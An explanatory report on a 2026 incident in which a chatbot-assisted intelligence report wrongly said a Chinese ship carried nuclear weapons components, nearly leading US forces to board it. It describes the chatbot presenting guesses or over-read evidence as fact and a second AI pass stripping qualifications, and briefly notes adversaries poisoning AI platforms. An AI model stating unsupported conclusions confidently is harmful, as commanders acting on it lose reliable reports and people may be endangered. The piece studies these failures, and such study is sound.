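# The false AI-assisted intelligence report that nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in 2026

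## What CNN reported, and the background to it

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that US forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. The report had circulated in the US military that spring, during the war between the United States and Iran, and claimed that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. US forces prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board it, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation was due to start, officials examined the report more closely. They found that an analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot built on a large language model, and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. The boarding never took place. Nearly everything the public knows about the incident comes from CNN's story.

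### Who told CNN what

Katie Bo Lillis and Zachary Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, rely on unnamed sources for the incident itself. This is normal for a story about a classified operation, because officials who discuss one with a reporter risk losing their jobs and possibly being prosecuted. The reporters say how many sources they have for most steps in the account, and the number varies from step to step. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces these numbers unchanged in a long extract.

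| Claim | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|
| The military made plans to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board it | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were in the air | One of those two, plus another source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

The interception plan is the only detail all four sources agree on. The boarding party and the aircraft make the episode sound very close to disaster, but only two sources confirm each detail, and only one confirms both. The line about a war may be sound, but it is one source's opinion of what might have happened, not a factual claim like "planes were in the air".

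Lillis and Cohen write, without citing a source, that officials "dug deeper" and found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot. Presumably some or all of their four sources told them so, but the article doesn't say how many, even though this claim made the story news around the world.

CNN also quotes a few more unnamed people for context. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* (2026), a close paraphrase of CNN's text, quotes a former senior official on how much the government's in-house AI tools resemble commercial ones, and a source who knows current military policy on the use of AI in targeting. In what CNN quotes, neither claims to have seen the ship operation.

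### What is not public

CNN did not name the ship or its flag state, the country where it is registered. "Chinese ship" could mean a ship registered in China or one that a Chinese company owns but registers elsewhere, such as in Panama or Liberia, as is common in shipping. The difference matters because a ship on the high seas is under the law of its flag state.

The accounts give the date only as "this spring" and the location only as "the Middle East", which includes the Persian Gulf, the Red Sea and a large part of the Arabian Sea. They do not identify the analyst, the unit that was going to board the ship, the officer who ordered the operation or the officer who stopped it.

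CNN tried to find out what the ship was actually carrying and could not. It also did not report where the ship was going, as the news agency AFP pointed out in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The published accounts refer only to "a nuclear weapons program" and do not identify the country. Most readers will infer that the supposed weapons components were on their way to Iran, because there was a war against Iran, partly over its nuclear work. The officials who read the intelligence report may have assumed the same, or the report may have named Iran.

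The chatbot is also unidentified, and CNN could not establish whether it was a commercial product or a tool developed for the government. Without knowing which model it was, outsiders cannot look up how often it makes this kind of mistake or test it with a similar question.

Reports differ on where the analyst worked. The CNN extract refers to "a special operations command analyst". Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) places the analyst at US Special Operations Command Pacific (SOCPAC), the Hawaii-based command for special operations in the Pacific. Israel National News says the underlying information came from SOCPAC but the analyst belonged to "Special Operations Command". SOCPAC is the more likely employer, since CNN asked it for comment, but CNN would also have had reason to ask if SOCPAC had only supplied the material.

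### How the story changed as others retold it

CNN had published its article by 16:55 Greenwich time on 18 September. Raw Story published its own version a little over an hour later, and by midnight a maritime trade site, a technology site, a news agency and several general news outlets had followed. These later reports add no evidence, since they credit the account of the incident to CNN and cite no new witnesses. AFP put its own question to US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American military operations in the Middle East, but got no immediate answer.

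The retellings did change the story, mostly by making it more dramatic. CNN wrote of plans to "intercept" the vessel and of people preparing to "board" it. To intercept a ship is to stop it or close in on it; to board it is to put people on deck, usually for a search. The headline of ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) refers instead to a seizure, which means taking the ship and keeping it. *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* (Campbell, 2026), on the technology site Engadget, refers to a war in its title and to a near-attack on the ship in its summary line. CNN did not report an attack or a seizure as the plan, though a boarding can turn violent, and a search that finds weapons components would probably end in a seizure.

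The single source's remark about a war also changed as other outlets repeated it. CNN's article puts it in quotation marks and attributes it to one person. Slashdot's editors made it their headline without the quotation marks. So did CNN Indonesia in *Ini Bahaya AI, Nyaris Bikin AS &amp; China Perang Gegara Laporan Palsu!* (2026), whose title states that a false report nearly sent the two countries to war. In the Daily Beast, Ornedo's *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* (2026) blames Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's policy, whereas CNN's source had blamed one intelligence report.

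Some of the smaller changes matter more because they alter who did what. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says "a special operations command analyst" found out that AI had generated the report. In CNN's text, the analyst put the report together and other officials found the problem. The Post seems to have misread one long sentence, but the error reverses the lesson, because it has the analyst correcting his or her own work, whereas in CNN's account an outside check worked, though late. The summary line above AFP's story in The Straits Times blames an analyst for mistaking the cargo, while the story itself blames the chatbot.

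Other outlets also muddled CNN's source counts. ynet attributes both the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources. The Jerusalem Post attributes the aircraft to "the two other sources", as if one pair had confirmed the boarding party and a separate pair the aircraft. Most accounts say SOCPAC and the Pentagon did not respond to CNN's requests for comment, but Raw Story says they declined to comment.

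Some outlets embellished the story, but *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), on the shipping news site gCaptain, is one of the more careful versions. Schuler keeps to "intercept and board" and says that the cargo is unknown. But he too leaves out the source of the claim about the aircraft, which came from two unnamed people, so it reads as an established fact.

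### How far to trust the account

CNN described its four sources as "familiar with the episode", which doesn't show whether they learned of it independently. If they took part in the operation or saw the message traffic at the time, their agreement is strong evidence. If they all heard about it afterwards from the same briefing, their agreement is worth little more than the word of whoever gave the briefing.

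Their motives are hidden too. People inside the military who think the Pentagon is adopting AI too fast would have had a reason to pass on this story and tell it vividly. The timing might also have suited someone, because China's president, Xi Jinping, was due in Washington on 24 September, six days after publication, for talks in which AI was expected to come up, according to The Jerusalem Post. None of this shows that anyone exaggerated, but it is a reason to trust the plain facts, such as a plan and its cancellation, more than the language used to describe them.

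On the other hand, the reporting appears careful. Lillis and Cohen distinguish what four people told them from what two did, and they say they could not find out what the cargo was or what kind of chatbot the analyst used. Someone inventing a scandal would be unlikely to leave out the cargo. The error they describe is also common with this technology.

The Trump administration had by then spent months attacking CNN's coverage of the war. In March 2026 the White House published *CNN Is Lying to Undermine Operation Epic Fury’s Crushing Success*, which used the American name for the campaign against Iran. CNN had reported that the Pentagon and the National Security Council failed to plan for Iran's willingness to close the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow passage through which tankers leave the Persian Gulf, and that senior officials had admitted this to lawmakers in a classified briefing. The White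 House called this fiction and quoted two senators. Tom Cotton, chairman of the Intelligence Committee, said that "whoever leaked this lied". Tim Sheehy, who had received a classified briefing, called the claim "categorically false".

That dispute has some bearing on the ship story, since both stories depend on unnamed people describing secret matters. If CNN's sources misled it in March, other sources could have misled it in September. But the rebuttal is weaker than it sounds. Its main argument is that the military has had plans for a closure of the strait for decades, which does not show that the people who launched this war expected to need them. Both senators are also Republicans defending a Republican president's war. Their dispute with CNN is a reminder that its anonymous sources can be contested, but it gives little reason to disbelieve what four such sources said about a different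 matter six months later.

On the day the story came out, the Pentagon said it was committed to "rigorous verification" of intelligence, as Europa Press reported in *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026). That statement neither confirms nor contradicts the story. Silence from SOCPAC and CENTCOM is no more informative, because military commands routinely say nothing about classified operations, whether or not they happened. An administration so ready to call CNN a liar would have had every reason to deny an entirely invented story, and a detailed denial from a named official would be substantial evidence against it.

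The core of the account is probably true: an analyst used AI to make a false report, US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship, and the operation was cancelled late. How close the boarding party came to the ship is much less certain.

### The war with Iran up to the spring

CNN (2026) reported on 31 August that the war had passed its six-month mark, so it began around the end of February. The White House listed the war's aims as destroying Iran's ballistic missiles and the factories that make them, destroying its navy, ending its support for allied armed groups, and guaranteeing that it would never threaten anyone with nuclear weapons. The last aim explains why a report of nuclear components at sea would have caused alarm so quickly.

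The US military used AI heavily from the start of the war. According to earlier reports cited by The Decoder, it was the first war in which the US military used AI to select targets on a large scale. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* covers a missile strike on an Iranian school in late February that killed an estimated 120 children. Investigators traced the strike to an intelligence analyst's note that others missed and to computer systems that did not exchange information.

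By late March the fighting was hurting both sides and the world economy. CNN's *The Story Is with Elex Michaelson* (2026) reported on 28 March that an Iranian attack on an air base had wounded at least ten American troops, and that oil had reached its highest price since the war began. A two-week ceasefire followed in early April, and Hegseth and General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, briefed the press about it on 8 April. The talks went badly. On 17 April, according to CNN's *Erin Burnett Outfront* (2026), President Trump said Iran had "agreed to everything", which an Iranian source dismissed as "alternative facts". The two governments still disagreed over the Strait of Hormuz and over uranium enrichment, which produces fuel for reactors and, taken further, material for bombs.

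A month later the war was close to resuming. CNN's *The Brief with Jim Sciutto* (2026) reported on 18 May that Trump would "hold off" on an attack planned for the next day. The same broadcast covered agreements from a summit between Trump and Xi. By 25 May, Secretary of State Marco Rubio was calling a deal with Iran "still a work in progress" (CNN, 2026). No lasting peace followed, and at the end of August the United States and Iran were trading strikes again after some weeks of calm.

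The missing date matters because the circumstances changed so much over the spring. "Spring" could mean late March, when missiles were flying and American commanders were making hurried decisions. It could equally mean mid-May, during a lull, when negotiators were discussing enrichment and the American and Chinese presidents were meeting or had just met. Boarding a Chinese ship would have been a serious act in either month, but the pressure on the people reading the intelligence and the consequences of a mistake would have been different.

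### Two commands, and how an intelligence report comes about

The US military divides most of the world among regional commands, each led by a senior officer who directs the American forces in that region. CENTCOM covers the Middle East, Central Asia and some neighbouring countries. Its commander in the spring of 2026 was Admiral Brad Cooper. CENTCOM would normally run an operation against a ship in Middle Eastern waters, but it is unclear from CNN's account who was in charge of this one.

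SOCPAC, a smaller and more specialised body, directs special operations forces for the regional command that covers the Pacific and most of Asia. These forces are small, highly trained units that carry out raids and reconnaissance and train foreign troops. SOCPAC's area includes China but not the Middle East, which may be why a command in Hawaii held information on a Chinese ship that had sailed into a war there. If so, the information passed from one region's command to another's before anyone acted on it, and the people preparing to act were probably thousands of miles from the person who did the analysis.

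An intelligence report is a document in a standard format that gives military users information or an assessment. The process normally starts when someone with a decision to make has a question, such as what a certain ship is carrying. Collectors gather material that might answer it, and specialists make it usable by translating conversations, decoding signals or matching a radio transmission to a vessel. An analyst then compares the pieces, decides which to believe, and writes a judgement. Ideally, a colleague or supervisor challenges that judgement before the report goes to commanders and staff who have never seen the raw material.

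The report on the Chinese ship drew on three kinds of material. The first was information about the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo. A manifest typically gives a short description of each consignment with its weight, sender and recipient, and its accuracy depends on the honesty and precision of the people who filled it in. The second was signals intelligence, which is information obtained by intercepting communications and other electronic emissions, such as a radio call between a ship and a port agent. The third was open-source intelligence, which comes from publicly available material. For a merchant ship, that might include company registers, port notices and websites that track vessels using the position signals they broadcast.

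The same document can contain both information and assessments, which deserve different amounts of trust. If it says a ship stopped broadcasting its position on a certain night, that is information, and a second receiver can confirm it. The conclusion that the crew was hiding something is an assessment, which depends on what else the analyst knows, such as whether other ships in the area went quiet that night because somebody was jamming the signals. Unless someone has inspected the cargo, "The ship is carrying components of a nuclear weapons program" is also an assessment, and it needs strong evidence.

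According to CNN, the analyst gave this part of the work to the chatbot, then used AI again to turn the result into a standard report. Language models are prone to hallucination, which means presenting a false statement as fact, in the same fluent and confident prose as a true one. One of CNN's sources called the error about the ship a hallucination and said there had been other such cases in the intelligence agencies since these tools spread through the government. The word fits if the chatbot invented something about the cargo, but less well if it drew a bad conclusion from real records.

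## How the chatbot misidentified the cargo

The published accounts describe the analysis in only a few sentences. The analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence and gave a wrong answer about the cargo. The wording of the question, the documents the chatbot used and its answer are all secret, so any explanation of the mistake is inference, though some fit the known facts better than others.

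### What the analyst put in

Schuler, following CNN, writes that the analyst's query used "intelligence related to the vessel's manifest". That could mean a copy of the manifest, a colleague's summary of it, or an intercepted message that mentioned the cargo. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes signals intelligence "about the ship's manifest". If Feng is right, the chatbot may never have had the manifest, only other people's conversations about it. A port agent on the phone might refer to "the pumps" or "the second lot", which gives much less information than a written cargo list. But Feng may have just combined two of CNN's sentences.

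The accounts also leave unclear whether the analyst or the chatbot chose the evidence. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the chatbot drawing on classified and open-source material by itself. In Feng's version, the analyst used the chatbot to combine the two, possibly just by pasting intercepts into the conversation. An analyst who pastes in documents knows what the answer is based on, but may never look at documents the software finds. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* traces the manifest information to SOCPAC, so the analyst probably supplied that part and the system found the rest.

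According to an extract on Slashdot, CNN reported that the chatbot "inaccurately identified the material the ship was carrying". Read literally, this means the chatbot got the goods themselves wrong, but if CNN used "identified" loosely, the chatbot may have named the goods correctly and been wrong about their purpose. The source who called the report "entirely false" could have meant either. The difference matters for preventing a repeat, because checking the manifest again would expose a mistake about the goods but might not expose one about their purpose.

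### What is known of the tool

The chatbot may have been a commercial product or a government one. TechSpot paraphrases an official as saying that a government chatbot would probably be a copy of a commercial product with government intelligence added. Either way, the same kind of model would have written the answer, with the same tendency to make things up. The main difference would be which documents it could access.

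Intelligence agencies had built such tools before. Fortune (2024) described Osiris, a CIA system used by thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies. It ran on several commercial models, wrote annotated summaries and let analysts ask follow-up questions. The CIA's chief technology officer at the time, Nand Mulchandani, advised treating models like these as a "crazy, drunk friend", who can be insightful but also makes things up. Osiris used only unclassified and commercially available data, whereas the analyst's chatbot drew on classified intercepts.

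Those intercepts are the best clue to where the chatbot ran. The US military keeps Secret and Top Secret material on networks separate from the public internet, and a program needs specific approval to handle it there. Ordinary office chatbots don't have that approval. For example, Cody (2026) reports in *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* that the two chatbots the Pentagon added to its general-purpose AI site in August 2026 may handle sensitive but unclassified information. The analyst can't have used them on that site, because they were added months after the incident, but they illustrate the usual limit. If the analyst followed the rules, the chatbot was probably on a classified network.

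This inference could be wrong. The analyst might have typed secret material into a tool that was not authorised to receive it, though that would have been a serious security breach, and the accounts of the incident mention none. Or the chatbot might have seen only a summary of the intercepts with the secret details removed.

The US military used commercial AI models in its systems during the war. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that CENTCOM used Anthropic's Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System. But the analyst worked for a different command, so CENTCOM's use of Claude is no evidence of which tool the analyst used.

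Running on a classified network may make a chatbot look more trustworthy than it is. Approval to run there means that security officials think the system will keep secrets, and doesn't show that its answers are true. Such a network can also make open-source work harder, because someone has to copy public material from the internet, and the copies may be incomplete or old.

### How a chatbot answers from documents

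A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, based on patterns from its training. That training doesn't cover a particular ship's current cargo, so engineers connect the model to a store of documents, an arrangement called retrieval-augmented generation.

Before anyone asks a question, a program cuts the documents into passages of perhaps a few hundred words. A separate model turns each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. When an analyst types a question, the system turns it into numbers too and finds the passages whose numbers are closest. It then gives the language model the closest few passages, along with the question and an instruction such as "answer from these sources", and the model writes an answer. More elaborate systems let the model run several searches and open whole files,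 but they work on the same principle.

This works well for questions such as "When did the ship leave port?", if one of the documents contains the date. It is less reliable when the answer isn't in the store, because the search still returns the closest passages unless its designers have set a minimum closeness. Closeness also depends on subject and wording, so a question about a Chinese ship, Iran and centrifuges will bring up passages about Chinese firms, Iran and centrifuges, even if they have nothing to do with that ship. The model that writes the answer can compare its draft with the passages, and good models often do, but it has no separate way to check the answer against the world. If the passages are about the wrong ship, an answer that follows them faithfully will also be wrong.

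### Goods that fit two stories

Many parts used in nuclear programs are also ordinary industrial goods. Governments call these dual-use goods and publish lists of them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of 48 governments including China and the United States that coordinate their controls on nuclear exports, maintains one list. The US Commerce Control List follows that list closely.

One item on both lists is the frequency converter, an electronic box that changes the frequency of an alternating current. Factories use these converters to control the speed of electric motors in fans, pumps and conveyor belts. A gas centrifuge, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas, also needs one because its motor runs on current at a far higher frequency than the grid's 50 or 60 hertz. The lists therefore cover converters that have an output of at least 40 volt-amperes in more than one phase,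 operate at 600 hertz or more, and control frequency to better than 0.2%.

Suppose the manifest listed "Frequency converters, 6 crates, 1,900 kg, HS 8504.40" (an invented example). HS 8504.40 is a customs code that covers static converters of all kinds, including phone chargers. None of the three conditions appears in the entry. The crates could hold drives for a water company's pumps, which would be legal to ship almost anywhere, or the kind that a centrifuge plant needs. The entry would probably look the same in both cases, and a smuggler would word it to match a legal shipment. According to the control lists, makers also sell such equipment under other names, such as "variable speed drives" or "AC power supplies".

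More detail about the converter helps, but it may not reveal the intended use. If the maker's data sheet gives a maximum output of 400 hertz, the converter falls outside the controls, and a centrifuge plant is unlikely to want it. Some makers cap their ordinary drives just below 600 hertz to keep them outside the controls. A converter that reaches 1,000 hertz may meet the conditions for control and still be meant for a harmless use. At that frequency, a two-pole motor turns about 60,000 times a minute, which is a normal speed for the spindles that drill circuit boards. Telling these uses apart requires knowing who the buyer is, and the "recipient" on a manifest may be a freight company.

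The invented entry supports, at most, the claim that the ship was carrying frequency converters of unknown type, some kinds of which can be used in uranium enrichment. It doesn't show that the converters were the controlled kind or that the buyer was working on a bomb, and both would have to be true to call the cargo "components of a nuclear weapons program."

CNN did not report that the ship carried frequency converters or any other dual-use goods. The example only shows that even an accurate manifest can leave much about a cargo uncertain.

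### Where the answer could have gone wrong

The search may have returned the wrong document. Ships can share or change names, and the reliable identifier is a seven-digit number that a hull keeps for life. A search that matches similar text could easily return the record of a different vessel with the same name, or of the same vessel's cargo on an earlier voyage. It could also return unreliable public material. War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, published a warning that adversaries are polluting particular AI platforms so that they give false answers. Nothing connects that practice to this ship, and an adversary would need an unusual motive to plant a story that could lead American troops to board a Chinese ship.

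A chatbot can also make a false connection between reliable sources. Chinese company names lose information when written in English letters, so two firms with different names in Chinese can look identical. If one intercept named the sender of the crates, and an old court file named a similar-sounding firm that had supplied Iran, a model might treat them as the same company. There are real court files about shipments to Iran through China. In 2016 a US court sentenced a Chinese citizen, Sihai Cheng, to nine years in prison for his part in sending American pressure gauges, useful for enriching uranium, to Iran by that route. A search for "China", "Iran" and "nuclear components" would probably find his case.

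Or the search may have worked, and the model may have read too much into a vague entry. It would then have taken a statement that some kinds of converters have uses in enrichment to mean that these converters were for enrichment. Human analysts make this mistake too. A model is perhaps more prone to it when the question calls for a definite answer and the passages it has been given are all about nuclear smuggling.

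The error may have come from the question itself. "Which nuclear components is this ship carrying?" assumes that there are nuclear components on board, while "What is this ship carrying?" does not. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) describes a test in which an AI tool for lawyers was asked why Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg had dissented in the Supreme Court case that legalised same-sex marriage. She had joined the majority, but the tool accepted the false premise and added more false information about the case.

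Finally, if the documents had nothing on what was in the crates, the chatbot may have produced a plausible guess when it should have indicated that the information was missing.

An investigator with the right records could tell these failures apart.

| What went wrong | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Wrong or irrelevant document | The passages behind the answer concern another ship, another voyage or other goods |
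| Sources wrongly joined | Each statement matches a real document, but no document links them |
| Vague entry over-read | The correct manifest entry is there, and the answer is more specific than the entry |
| Leading question | The same question in neutral words gets a different answer |
| Guess | Details in the answer appear in no document, and they change when someone asks again |

The most useful record for an investigator would be the saved conversation, including the exact question, the passages the search returned and the model version. The investigator could then rerun the query twenty or thirty times, reword it, and remove one document at a time to see when the nuclear components disappear from the answer. Without that record, the investigator would have only the finished intelligence report and the analyst's memory. Asking the chatbot to explain its answer would help little, because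 the explanation would also be generated text and just as likely to be wrong. It isn't publicly known whether the military kept such a log or ran such tests.

These failures can also combine, and in this case they probably did. A chatbot given a list of ordinary goods and a neutral question is unlikely to bring up nuclear weapons, so something else must have introduced the subject. It could have been the analyst's question, an intercept, or a passage about smuggling that the search retrieved. Most likely, the chatbot had real but vague information about the cargo, along with a question or documents about Iran's nuclear program, and wrongly connected the two. This explanation rests on little evidence, and the log could disprove it.

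### Why models guess

A model that always admitted when it lacked evidence would have done no harm here. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025), a paper by four researchers, three of them at OpenAI, tries to explain why models often fail to admit this. Part of the explanation concerns how models first learn, and the rest concerns how developers grade them.

The first part compares writing true statements with a task that looks easier, namely judging whether a given statement is true. Suppose that half the statements in a test are true and half are plausible errors. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every piece of text, and an examiner can count everything above a certain probability as "true". A model that hardly ever wrote false statements would have to give them very low probabilities, so it would do well on the test. It follows that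 a model which does badly on the test must also write falsehoods. The paper turns this into a lower bound:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid answers and |E| is the number of wrong ones. Most factual questions have many more wrong answers than right ones, so the ratio |V|/|E| is small. The last term, δ, measures the model's miscalibration, or how far its probabilities depart from how often things occur in its training data. It tends to be small after the first stage of training. If a model misjudges 15% of the statements, the ratio is 0.01 and δ is 0.02, then the model must write falsehoods at least 27% of the time (2 × 0.15 − 0.01 − 0.02).

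Claims about facts that follow no pattern, such as people's birthdays, are hard to judge because there is nothing to reason from. The paper shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. The contents of a crate on a particular ship are also this kind of fact, and are even harder to judge because they were almost certainly not in the training data at all.

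The bound applies to a model that has completed only the first stage of training, in which it learns to imitate text. Developers then train it further to be a useful assistant, and it could learn to say "I don't know" at that stage. The second part of the paper argues that the usual tests discourage this. Most of them give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. Guessing can therefore only help a model's score, so a developer who wants high scores will end up with a model that guesses. The paper proposes penalties for wrong answers. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right.

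Supplying documents doesn't eliminate the problem, because a model still benefits from guessing when the search doesn't find the answer. The theory fits the ship case if the chatbot had no good evidence about the cargo and answered anyway. It is much less relevant if the search returned another ship's records, because the chatbot would then have correctly described that ship's cargo.

### How often answers from documents are wrong

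Magesh and colleagues ran the test that most resembles the analyst's situation, because the tools they tested served professionals and searched a closed collection of trusted documents. They put more than 200 legal questions to products from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and had people check the answers. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without a document collection. Retrieval therefore helped a lot but did not eliminate hallucinations. The tests date from 2024, and some of the questions were deliberately awkward, so a tool in 2026 should have done better in ordinary use.

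Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, ranks models on a simpler task. Each model summarises a document using only what is in it, and another program checks for statements the document doesn't support. On short news articles, the best models had reached error rates of around 1%. In November 2025 Vectara switched to about 7,700 longer and more varied documents, including legal, medical and financial ones. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which ranked near the top, then had unsupported statements in 3.3% of its summaries. Several much more powerful models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were above 10%. Perhaps they added more conclusions of their own, which is useful in many kinds of work but leads to errors when a manifest is vague.

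*HalluHard* (Fan et al., 2026), published shortly before the incident, is a harder test. It used 950 opening questions about court cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming, asked follow-up questions, and required the models to cite a source for each factual claim. A program then looked up the sources to check the claims. The strongest combination, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, still had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Often the source existed but did not contain what the model had attributed to it.

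These figures vary so much because the tasks ranged from summarising one page to answering a string of difficult questions from scattered sources. The analyst's query, which mixed cargo data, intercepts and public records, was closer to the difficult end. But none of the three studies used intelligence material, so none of their percentages gives the chance that this particular answer would be wrong.

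### Would a newer model have avoided the error?

The model the analyst used is unknown, and it may just as well have been one of the best available that spring as an outdated one. Many readers of The Maritime Executive's account will have concluded that it was outdated, because the article opens by observing that false results are a particular problem with older, cheaper chatbots and that the most advanced recent models produce fewer of them.

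In an earlier CNN article about AI errors in newsrooms, the computer scientist Chris Callison-Burch said that hallucinations had become rarer as developers got chatbots to spend more time thinking before they answer. When OpenAI released the paper by Kalai and colleagues, it compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The newer model made fewer errors because it guessed much less often, not because it knew more. If the chatbot simply guessed what the ship was carrying, a model that guesses less might well have told the analyst that the documents did not show what was in the crates.

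In Vectara's ranking, by contrast, some of the newest and strongest models of late 2025 strayed from their documents more often than smaller ones, so progress on one kind of error did not guarantee progress on another. Models have improved considerably since the spring of 2026, and a current one would be more likely to detect that a cargo entry was vague or that two similarly named companies might not be the same.

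How much a better model would have helped depends on which failure occurred. A better model should be less likely to guess or read too much into the evidence, and it may dispute the premise of a leading question. It can sometimes detect that a document belongs to another ship if the document contains the ship's number or a date that doesn't fit. But it can't correct a false manifest, or find out who will ultimately receive six crates of converters if nobody has collected that information. In that case, the right answer would have been that the cargo was unknown. A better model would have been more likely to give that answer, but the analyst would still have had to accept it rather than rephrase the question.

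## How the answer became an official-looking report

The chatbot's wrong answer about the cargo could do little harm while only the analyst had seen it. According to CNN, the analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated in the military. Lillis and Cohen write that the report "immediately set off alarm bells".

Published accounts differ on how much the software did. The Maritime Executive describes the second use of AI as formatting, while TechSpot says the analyst used it to write the report. If the AI wrote new sentences rather than only arranging existing ones under headings, it could have changed the claim. It isn't public whether the analyst used the same chatbot both times, or how closely they read the result before sending it on.

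### What the second use of AI added

A military intelligence report typically opens with its date, classification, originating unit and subject, followed by short, impersonal paragraphs. The fixed layout helps officers find the main point quickly. It also used to be a modest sign of quality, because people who could write a proper report had usually been trained, and writing one gave them time to notice doubts. A language model can turn any text, including a wrong answer, into a report with the same layout and tone in seconds.

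Schuler suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like an ordinary intelligence report. That seems to be his own inference, though a reasonable one. The Maritime Executive describes the report as "formatted like any other" and writes that commanders treated it as accurate.

Rewriting can also make a claim stronger. Suppose the chatbot had answered: "The manifest lists frequency converters. Some converters are used to enrich uranium, and the sender's name resembles that of a firm that once supplied Iran, so the cargo could be related to a nuclear program." A report based on this invented answer might read: "Vessel is transporting components of a nuclear weapons program. Sources: signals intelligence, open sources." The report omits "could be" and the fact that the link to Iran rests on a similar name, though each change looks like ordinary editing. The source line is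 accurate in a way, since the chatbot did draw on intercepts, but it makes the conclusion seem to come from them when none of them contains it.

Language models tend to drop qualifications in this way. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models often turned a cautious finding about one group of patients into a general statement, and their summaries were nearly five times as likely as human-written ones to overgeneralise like this. Asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse. Those texts were scientific, though, and nobody outside the military can compare the chatbot's answer about the ship with the report that followed, so the report may have been no more definite than the answer.

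The second use of AI made the report better written but added no evidence about what was in the hold, unless the analyst also supplied new documents, which no account mentions. Without new documents, the software had only the earlier answer and the material behind it.

The type of report would have affected how people read it. Some military formats are for raw information and carry a standard warning that it has not been fully evaluated, while others are for assessments. A chatbot's conclusion fits neither well, because no source reported it and the analyst may not have reasoned it through. Readers of a raw report could easily have assumed that somebody on an intercepted call had mentioned nuclear components, while readers of an assessment would have assumed that an analyst had weighed the evidence. CNN described the document as a standard intelligence report, which could mean either type.

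### What American analytic standards require

The US government adopted written standards for this kind of work after human analysts made serious mistakes. The Belfer Center (2024), a research institute at Harvard, traces the standards to the inquiries into the attacks of 11 September 2001 and into the false intelligence about Iraq's weapons. Congress passed a law in 2004 making the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, responsible for the quality of their analysis.

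One of the errors about Iraq resembles the one about the ship. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges to enrich uranium, and the US government used this as evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Centrifuge experts at the US Department of Energy correctly judged that the tubes were more suitable for artillery rockets. The mistake, which involved no chatbot, happened because the tubes had more than one possible use and the CIA strongly expected them to be for a nuclear program.

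The main set of standards is Intelligence Community Directive 203, or ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015). It replaced a version from 2007. Several of its requirements bear directly on the report about the ship:

- **Sources.** A report should identify the sources and methods behind its judgements and describe anything that affects their quality, such as age, gaps or possible deception.
- **Uncertainty.** It should state how likely a judgement is and explain the reasons for doubt. The directive assigns percentages to the permitted words: "unlikely" means 20–45%, "likely" 55–80%, and "almost certain" 95–99%.
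- **Fact and judgement.** It should separate the underlying information from the analyst's assumptions and conclusions, and explain what follows if an important assumption is wrong.
- **Alternatives.** It should assess other plausible explanations, especially when an improbable event would have serious consequences.

If the report on the invented cargo of converters had met these standards, it would probably not have led anyone to send up aircraft. It might have read: "The manifest lists six crates of frequency converters of unknown type. We assume the sender is the firm that supplied Iran in the past, but the only evidence is a similar name. If the assumption is wrong, nothing else connects the cargo to a nuclear program. The converters are very unlikely to be for enrichment, and an ordinary industrial buyer is more probable."

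Directive 206 requires analysts to cite the sources of the information in a finished product so that a reader with the right clearance can look them up. In December 2024, ODNI supplemented it with a standard for public and commercial data. Federal News Network reported that the standard covers how analysts must cite such material, including services that use AI.

Both directives date from January 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' list. ODNI has since amended Directive 203 twice without changing its analytic requirements. The first amendment reorganised the office that hears analysts' complaints, and the second requires analysts to take annual training in the standards. ODNI's official list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included both in April 2026, so they were current when the report about the ship circulated.

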